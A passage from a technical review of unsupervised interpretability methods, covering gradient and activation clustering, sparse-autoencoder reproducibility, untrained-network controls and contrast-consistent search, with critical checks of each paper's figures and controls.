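If an atom captures how the documents changed the model, moving the weights along it should strengthen or weaken the corresponding behaviour. In one test, this raised the share of responses with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%. In another, it reduced requests for clarification from 50% to 0%. The method found these directions without labels, but a person had to name the atoms before anyone could choose a suitable test.

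The atoms for both behaviours have low coherence, ranking 41st and 38th. Coherence measures how similar the documents' gradients are overall, whereas steering depends on how their shared part affects the model's output. Documents with bulleted lists cover many subjects, so most of each gradient may be unrelated to lists, but the small part they share can still change the format. A highly coherent atom may also have little effect if it strengthens something the model already does, such as answering arithmetic questions with a number. Ranking atoms by coherence can therefore place some of the most useful ones low on the list.

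Suppressing a behaviour is generally easier than producing it. A model can stop asking for clarification by answering, guessing or writing nonsense, but it has to get the format right to produce a bulleted list. A large enough random change to the weights might suppress clarification requests too, so a random change of the same size is an important comparison.

The atom for clarification requests is named "systematic refusal", which could mislead a reader interested in safety. Its documents are requests that the model can't carry out as written, such as an instruction to summarise a missing passage, and have nothing to do with declining harmful requests. Removing the behaviour entirely could make the model worse, since asking for the missing passage is the right response.

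Detectors that match text patterns don't measure whether a response is sensible. One that searches for phrases such as "please provide" would miss requests worded differently, and would give the same score to a model that answers sensibly and one that invents the missing passage. Counting bullet points doesn't show whether the list answers the question. Human readers would need to check a sample of the steered responses.

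### Gradient clusters that match known groups

Researchers can test gradient clustering more directly on data whose groups they already know. Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025), in *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, did this with maths solutions written by two models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They computed each solution's gradient in a third model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. They then reduced the gradients to fewer dimensions by random projection, which multiplies them by a matrix of random signs and roughly preserves the angles between them. Finally, they clustered the projected gradients.

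The clusters matched the models that wrote the answers with an F1 score of 98.7%. The team used the models' identities only for scoring, so the result is good evidence that gradients can separate the two sources. It is weaker evidence about skills, because the two models also have distinct writing styles. Clustering the text itself might have worked as well, but the team doesn't report that comparison.

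Their purpose was to make repeated attempts at a problem more varied. A model trained on several strategies often commits to one of them on a given problem, so all its attempts fail together. Suppose one strategy succeeds 30% of the time on a problem and the other never does. A model that picks one strategy at random and uses it for all ten attempts has about a 49% chance of solving the problem. Five attempts with each strategy give

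1 − 0.7⁵ × 1⁵ ≈ 83%.

To control the choice, Wu and colleagues trained either a separate model on each cluster or one model with a different prefix for each cluster, then divided the attempts equally among the clusters. On the solutions from two authors, grouping by gradient improved results almost as much as grouping by actual author. On NuminaMath, a collection of maths problems and solutions with no known groups, training with the clusters improved results by up to 10% over ordinary training.

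The gain on NuminaMath doesn't show that the clusters represent different strategies, and the team doesn't describe what the clusters contain. In an earlier experiment on number puzzles, dividing the training data at random sometimes helped too, though less than dividing it by the true search method. Dividing NuminaMath at random would be the natural control.

Sridharan, Ravikumar and colleagues (2025), in *GradientSpace*, object that random projection discards information. They cluster full LoRA gradients, adding each one to a cluster as they go to avoid storing them all. They then train a separate set of LoRA matrices for each cluster and a small model that routes each new request to one of the sets. They report better accuracy than earlier clustering methods in maths, coding, finance and creative writing, and describe the clusters as "latent skills".

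They also found little correlation between how similar two examples' gradients are and how similar their meanings are. Gradients therefore contain information that clustering by meaning would miss, though not necessarily about skills. One of their theorems states that the gradients within any cluster vary no more than those in the whole dataset, but the proof relies on the law of total variance, which guarantees this only for the average over clusters. For example, if 98 gradients are 0 and the other two are 10 and 14, the variance is 2.9 for the whole set but 4 for a cluster containing just 10 and 14.

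*Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (2026) divides coding instructions into four clusters using gradients from CodeLlama-7B. In a manual check of 400 sampled instructions, 328 (82%) belonged to the most common category in their cluster. But the researchers chose each cluster's category after reading its samples. As with POLCA's carry clusters, the figure also means little without each category's share of the whole dataset.

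### Different ways of continuing a prompt

All these methods group training examples. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) instead groups the different answers a model might give to one prompt. A model can produce two answers with the same meaning in different ways, and a researcher who traces the mechanism behind only one answer would miss this.

They sampled 500 different continuations of up to 20 tokens from Qwen3-8B for each of 300 ambiguous questions. They described each continuation by its meaning, which a separate language model summarised as a list of numbers, and by the mechanism behind it. To describe the mechanism, they used transcoders, which are sparse dictionaries that approximate the non-attention block in each layer. Much as Ge's team had done, they multiplied each prompt feature's activation by its gradient to estimate its effect, but in this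 case the effect was on the scores of the continuation's tokens. They then averaged the results over those tokens.

The clustering minimises

H + β[γDₘ + (1 − γ)Dₐ].

Dₘ is the typical distance between a continuation's meaning and the centre of its cluster, and Dₐ is the corresponding distance for its mechanism. H is the entropy of the clusters, which rises as the continuations spread over more of them. More probable continuations have more weight in all three terms. A larger β produces more clusters, and γ sets the balance between meaning and mechanism.

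The algorithm starts with a single cluster and repeats four steps until the total barely changes:

1. Assign each continuation to the cluster that suits it best, with a preference for large clusters.
2. Recalculate the centres, using averages for meaning and medians for mechanism.
3. Split a cluster if the errors would fall by more than the entropy would rise. Splitting a cluster with half the total probability into equal parts adds 0.5 × ln 2, or about 0.35, to H, so the weighted errors must fall by more than that.
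4. Remove a cluster if the entropy would fall by more than the errors would rise.

The balance between meaning and mechanism is much less even than γ suggests, because the two errors are on different scales. With β at 1 and γ at 0.5, the average meaning error was 0.18 and the average mechanism error was 9.15, so meaning accounted for only about 2% of the combined error. Even with γ at 0.9, it accounted for about 11%.

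In one example, the model named many different artists when asked who sang "If God was one of us". With a low β, the answers formed three clusters that differed mainly in style: a solo artist with the song title in bold, a band with extra details, and a solo artist with plain formatting. Each cluster contained many different names. Higher values of β split these clusters into five and then nine.

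### Do the clusters reflect different mechanisms?

Cho and colleagues compared their clusters with k-means clusters based on meaning alone or mechanism alone, choosing numbers of clusters that gave similar entropy. Their method had the lowest combined error in 94% of settings. But the baseline figures are puzzling. In one setting, the joint method put nearly everything in a single cluster and had a mechanism error of 18.9. K-means on mechanism alone used more clusters and had an error of 45.1, although splitting a group should reduce the error. K-means uses averages as centres instead of medians, but if the weighting is the same, that could at most double the error, so the two figures may not be comparable.

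The joint method also did less well on another model, Gemma3-4B, where k-means on mechanism alone had a lower combined error in four of nine settings.

Steering provides a better test. For each cluster, the team took the continuation closest to its centre and selected the five or ten features with the largest effects on it. They then strengthened or weakened those features and measured how the scores of continuations in the cluster changed. If the features matter for the whole cluster, stronger steering should raise the scores more. The table gives the range of rank correlations between steering strength and the change in scores over nine settings, using three ways of choosing the features:

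| Questions and model | Centre of joint cluster | Random member of joint cluster | Centre of meaning-only cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguous questions, Qwen3-8B | 0.20 to 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.22 | −0.13 to 0.05 |
| Exam questions, Qwen3-4B | 0.31 to 0.52 | 0.30 to 0.53 | −0.05 to 0.03 |
| Exam questions, Qwen3-8B | −0.04 to 0.08 | −0.01 to 0.10 | −0.04 to 0.03 |

In the first two rows, features from one continuation also influenced others in its joint cluster, which didn't happen with clusters based on meaning. This suggests that continuations in a joint cluster share something in the model's computation. This may be due entirely to the mechanism term, but the team didn't test that by steering with clusters based on mechanism alone. The central continuation was a better choice than a random cluster member only for the ambiguous questions.

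The method failed on exam questions with the larger model. Weakening the selected features should have lowered the scores, but it raised them by 4 to 5 points on average. Cho's team acknowledges that this result is much weaker. The team also has no systematic way to name the clusters, and a cluster can mix differences in the answer with differences in formatting or caution.

### Mathematical solutions grouped by approach

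Benchmarks usually sort maths problems by topic, such as algebra or geometry. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models' internal activity follows the same division. They gave 3,800 problems from five collections to eight open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. After each model wrote a solution, the team ran the problem and solution through it again to record its internal activity.

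For each part of the network, they recorded three numbers. Two measure the typical size of its activations over the solution. The third is

average activation size × (length of gradient ÷ length of parameters),

where the gradient is that of the model's loss on its own solution. They reduced the resulting list to 20 dimensions and applied k-means separately to each combination of model and collection. The algorithm could choose between 5 and 12 clusters and picked the number that separated them best. It produced 225 clusters over the 40 combinations. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, it chose five for every model. That is the fewest allowed, so there may be even fewer distinct groups.

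The team first compared the clusters with 200 random divisions into groups of the same sizes. The real clusters were more compact every time, but k-means would pass this test even on pure noise. A stricter control would be to run k-means on artificial data with the same overall spread.

Most clusters didn't correspond to topics. Only 37% had more than 70% of their members in one topic, and about half of those came from a collection with just one topic. In the two collections of competition problems, only one cluster in 86 passed this threshold.

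To find out what the clusters had in common, the team showed two language models the five solutions nearest each cluster's centre. A cluster counted as coherent if at least four of the five followed the same approach and the judge could describe it more specifically than by topic. As a control, the judges also saw sets of five solutions drawn at random from other clusters in the same combination:

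| Judge | Real clusters judged coherent | Control sets judged coherent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 11% |

One coherent cluster contained problems in geometry, algebra, number theory and precalculus. In each solution, the model turned the conditions into equations, eliminated variables and solved what was left. Another cluster covered only part of a single topic, arithmetic word problems. It contained the solutions that calculate several quantities in turn and then combine them.

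The large gap between real and control sets shows that the judges didn't find a common approach in just any five solutions. But the real sets contained the most typical members of each cluster, while the controls were random, so the figures may overstate how coherent whole clusters are.

Goudarzi and colleagues also clustered the solutions by their words, using the same procedure. In 82% of those clusters, more than 70% of the solutions shared a topic, so the internal measurements capture something different from vocabulary. But the judges didn't assess the word-based clusters. Some may also group solutions by approach within a topic, so the experiment doesn't show that clustering by internal measurements is better for finding approaches.

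### Asking for a different approach

For the last test, the team wrote two paraphrases of the original prompt for each of 50 problems, along with prompts that asked for different valid methods of solving the same problem. The prompts for different methods led to solutions in at least two clusters for 60% to 96% of problems, depending on the model. In seven of the eight models, 70% to 84% of paraphrases stayed in the same cluster as the original, but in Mistral-7B only 48% did.

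The two measures aren't directly comparable. A problem counts as shifted if any of its method prompts lands in a different cluster from the others, while each paraphrase is scored separately. For Qwen2.5-14B, 78% of paraphrases stayed in the same cluster. If the two paraphrases of a problem moved independently, at least one would move for 1 − 0.78², or about 39%, of problems. The fair comparison is then 60% for method prompts against about 39% for paraphrases, a smaller difference than the published figures suggest. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it is 84% against about 51%.

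Even after this adjustment, asking for a new method moves solutions between clusters more often than rewording the question does, so the clusters must depend on more than which problem is being solved. They could still reflect features that change with the method, such as the solution's length or the model's confidence in it, since the gradient tends to be larger when the model assigns lower probability to its own words. Comparing solutions of similar length and confidence would help separate these explanations. Goudarzi's team suggest a more direct test, which is to disable the components associated with one cluster and check whether the model mainly gets worse at problems that need that cluster's method.

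## Whether discovered structure is real, repeatable and the one sought

Nearly all the methods so far produce groups that people can read and name, but these groups may reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the network has learned. One way to check is to run the same method on an untrained network.

### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with SAEs trained on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several untrained versions of each. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained tables that convert tokens into numbers and back, and randomised the rest. A third was the checkpoint from before training. As a negative control, they fed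 the trained model fresh noise in place of each token, so that even repeated tokens had different inputs.

A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used the descriptions to predict which tokens in other examples activated those features. In Pythia-6.9B, the predictions were about as accurate for the randomised networks as for the trained one, while those for the noise control were near chance. Trained and randomised networks were easier to distinguish in the smallest models.

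A random network can produce readable features because it responds consistently to each token. Suppose the input vectors have the form x = Dz, where z is a list with only a few non-zero entries. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z,

which has the same sparse list z and a new set of directions. A dictionary could recover z even though the network has computed nothing useful. Real layers aren't linear, but in toy simulations Heap's team found signs that random non-linear layers also preserve this structure and may even sharpen it.

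The random networks' features were simpler, though. They tended to respond to one token or a few, and unlike the trained model's features, they didn't become more varied in later layers. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs have found something learned. The same caution applies to the many gradient and susceptibility clusters in which every prediction is of the same token. Running those methods on an untrained network would be a natural control.

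Some methods pass this kind of test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in the dimensions of a model's activations. On untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, none of 175 features reached the required score, and the unsupervised search found nothing among 200 candidates. On an untrained Mistral 7B, 11 of the 175 reached it, and the unsupervised search found one group, whose tokens included "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo". These results contrast clearly with Heap's, although the control used only one random initialisation per model.

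### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model, Gemma-2-2B, and restricted what the dictionary could learn. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values. In a milder version, they let each decoder direction move but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more.

The milder version did almost as well as an ordinary SAE. Its descriptions classified examples with 88% accuracy, against 90% for the ordinary SAE, and in another SAE design it reproduced 79% of the variation in the activations, against 85%. But this version is only partly random. A direction of length one that keeps a component of 0.8 along its starting direction can still have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The encoder was also free to learn.

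With the decoder completely fixed, the share of variation the SAE reproduced fell to 58%. Yet in one comparison, the best single feature for detecting a known concept was 70% accurate, the same as in an ordinary SAE. Korznikov's team note that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a given concept by chance. Finding one feature that detects a concept is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary has isolated that concept.

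Another test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others, as in real text. All four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%, in each case mostly the common ones. An SAE can therefore reproduce most of the variation in a model's activations and still miss most of the model's rare skills.

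### Chance in the movement of parameters

Researchers who look for patterns in a training run need a similar control. Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, asked whether the recent movement of a group of parameters helps predict where it will go next. They measured

residual = ‖(I − P)Δ‖ / ‖Δ‖,

where Δ is the group's movement over the next five checkpoints and P projects it onto the directions of the last five updates. They counted a group as predictable if the residual was below 0.7.

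Small groups of parameters can pass by chance. For random movement in D dimensions, the typical residual after projecting onto r directions is √((D − r)/D). With five updates, this is 0.83 for 16 parameters, not far above the threshold, and 0.999 for 4,096 parameters.

To measure how many groups would pass by chance, the team shuffled which parameters belonged to which group, keeping the group sizes and each parameter's history. In image classifiers, 31% of the 16-parameter groups in the main weight matrices passed, but so did about a quarter of the shuffled groups. When the team instead grouped parameters by role in an attention head, about 20% of the groups in one vision transformer passed, and almost no shuffled groups did.

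The choice of groups changed which network looked more predictable. With 16-parameter groups, a convolutional network looked more predictable than the vision transformer, but three measures that didn't use groups gave the opposite result. In Pythia, the predictable groups also changed during training, but Wang, Tang and Qi make no claim about what mechanisms these groups reflect.

*Representational drift in a code model* (2026) uses two other baselines for one layer of OpenCoder. The first assumes that each training step moves a parameter by η in an independent direction, so that D steps typically move it η√D. With OpenCoder's η of 0.0003, that is about 0.0095 over 1,000 steps. The weights moved 51% to 67% as far, so successive steps partly cancelled out. The second baseline is how far the weights of randomly chosen neurons in the same layer moved. The weights of the neurons that carried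 the behaviour under study differed from this by at most 1.4%, so how far a weight moves doesn't show whether it matters for a skill. In the Pythia-1B bracket test, too, changes that seemed specific to a component mostly followed changes across the whole model.

### Two dictionaries for the same network

If a dictionary reveals the features a model really uses, training it again should give the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same data in the same order. They differed only in their random starting weights.

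The features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. Suppose feature A1 has a similarity of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has a similarity of 0.8 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Both are closest to B1, but the algorithm pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, because that totals 1.6 and the other pairing totals 1.0. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

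Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same Pythia layer shared only 42% of their features. For a larger dictionary trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. Even with nine SAEs trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no match in any of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, but larger dictionaries reduced it, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to find every feature by making the dictionary bigger.

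Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reported more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. About 52% of the features appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% appeared in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the models and dictionary sizes differ and Gerasimov's team required only the decoder directions to match.

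The stable features also mattered more. Removing a set of them harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, although stable features were active only about 2.4 times as often.

Unstable features may still reflect something real. Three directions 120 degrees apart can rebuild any point in a plane using only positive activations. The same three directions turned by 60 degrees can too, but the nearest directions in the two sets have a cosine similarity of only 0.5. Two SAEs could therefore represent the same plane but share none of the features in it. Gerasimov's team found that the unstable features occupied similar regions in different SAEs. In artificial data, features that shared a plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the others almost always did. This shows that the explanation is possible, but it may not account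 for every unstable feature.

When the team repeatedly trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply. The descriptions could still score highly, so their scores didn't reveal this failure. But a repeatable result isn't necessarily interesting. Sorting predictions by their next token, for example, would give the same groups every time.

The amount of training data also affects which features an SAE finds. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well, but only 2% of its features closely matched the reference, compared with 29% for an SAE trained on 50 million tokens. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that another run would find the same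 features.

### Do clusters repeat?

Fewer researchers have tested clusters this way. Wang and colleagues grouped the attention heads of a two-layer transformer by their LLC curves, then applied the groups to three others trained with different seeds. The groups mostly carried over, with some mistakes: one head that attends to the previous token was grouped with heads that attend to the current token. Some of the models had developed only one induction head instead of two.

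Wang and colleagues found an unexpected structure, the spacing fin, in the susceptibility plots from all four of their training runs. It is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one run, although they compared the plots by eye. This does not show whether the hundreds of small clusters in Pythia-14M would reappear in a model trained from another seed.

Rerunning only the clustering algorithm is an easier test. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) divided 1,625 reasoning traces into four clusters and repeated k-means from 50 random starts. When another model's traces were assigned to the clusters, the same cluster received the largest share in 42 of the 50 repeats. The result therefore doesn't depend heavily on where k-means starts, but a retrained network might still produce different clusters.

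Retrained networks may also differ in what they have learned. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models that differed only in their seed. The models became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply, and slowly converged again if they were large enough. They agreed more on frequent tokens and on function words such as "of" than on rare tokens and content words. Clusters for grammar should therefore repeat more reliably than clusters for rare facts. A cluster that appears in only one model may be a real skill that the other model lacks.

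### Searching for truth without labels

A group can be real and repeatable and still not be what the researcher wanted. The best-known example is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). It tries to find out which answers a model represents as true, without using any correct answers. It has four steps:

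1. Write each question twice, once with the answer "yes" (x⁺) and once with "no" (x⁻).
2. Record the model's activations on both versions.
3. Subtract the average of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version and divide by their spread, then do the same for "no". Otherwise a probe could simply read which word was present.
4. Train a probe that turns the activations into a probability p that the answer is true.

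The probe minimises the average over all questions of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term penalizes the probe when the two probabilities don't add up to 1, since exactly one answer should be true. The second discourages the probe from giving both answers 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. The loss is the same if the probe labels every true answer false and every false answer true, so a person still has to decide whether a high probability means true or false.

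Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss doesn't favour truth. Take any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, and let h be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. A probe with

p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

satisfies the first term exactly, and one of its two probabilities is always zero. Its loss is therefore zero, the lowest possible. Averaging p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) to get the probe's final answer gives h, so the probe reports whether the question mentions an animal.

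The proof doesn't show that a probe trained on real activations will find such a property, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this. In one experiment, they added an irrelevant word, "Banana" or "Shed", to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes tended to detect which word had been added instead of whether the review was positive. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes could track her opinion instead. They conclude that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent, and expect that future unsupervised methods will also have difficulty distinguishing a model's own knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

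*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) responds by changing the third step. It clusters the questions by their activations, then normalises each cluster separately. Suppose that, along one direction, the "yes" versions have a value of 2 if the prompt ends in "Banana" and −2 if it ends in "Shed", and the "no" versions have the opposite values. With equal numbers of each prompt, the "yes" and "no" averages are both zero, so ordinary normalisation leaves the distraction in place. If "Banana" and "Shed" prompts form separate clusters, subtracting the "yes" and "no" averages separately within each cluster removes it. A direction for truth would remain if "yes" and "no" were correct equally often in each cluster.

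Normalisation helps with distractions that divide the questions into clusters, but it doesn't separate the model's knowledge from that of a simulated character, such as Alice. If Alice's opinions vary from question to question as the correct answers do, normalisation won't remove them either.

Methods for finding skills have the same problem. Gordon and colleagues, for instance, removed the shared response that would otherwise have dominated their clusters. Removing a pattern because it is uninteresting is reasonable, but it brings human judgement back into the method.

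### How far to trust the names

Researchers usually test a feature's description by having a language model use it to predict which other examples activate the feature. Korznikov's team gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages that strongly activated a feature and asked for a short description. A second copy of the model then used the description to classify 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 random ones that didn't. In a similar test by Paulo and Belrose, the average score was 0.72, and a quarter of the features scored above 0.8.

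Testing a description on equal numbers of members and non-members makes it look more precise than it is. Suppose a description classifies 90% of each correctly, and the feature is active in 1% of passages. Among 10,000 passages, the description would match 90 of the 100 members but also 990 non-members, so only one in 12 matches would be correct. Random non-members are also easy to reject. If a feature responds to one kind of legal citation, the description "legal text" will score well because few random passages concern law.

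A high description score doesn't show that a feature would reappear in another SAE. Paulo and Belrose found a feature for common words in formal and legal language whose description scored 0.91, but the feature matched to it in a second SAE had a similarity of only 0.27. In Ghosh's experiments, training SAEs on a deliberately varied selection of activations gave better description scores than random sampling in 79% of comparisons, but those SAEs generally reconstructed the activations less well.

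A feature's name can also make it sound more abstract than it is. A language model described one feature of a fully randomised Pythia-6.9B as nouns for people or entities with authority, but the three strongest examples that Heap's team list all contain the token "Stark", from "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

The wording of a feature's description can still indicate whether the feature is stable. Gerasimov's team found that 39% of the descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable ones, while the word "phrase" was much more common in descriptions of stable features. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

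The choice of non-members also matters when testing a cluster's name. If the cluster contains commas that follow an opening phrase, researchers should use commas in other positions as the non-members, so that recognising a comma isn't enough to pass the test.
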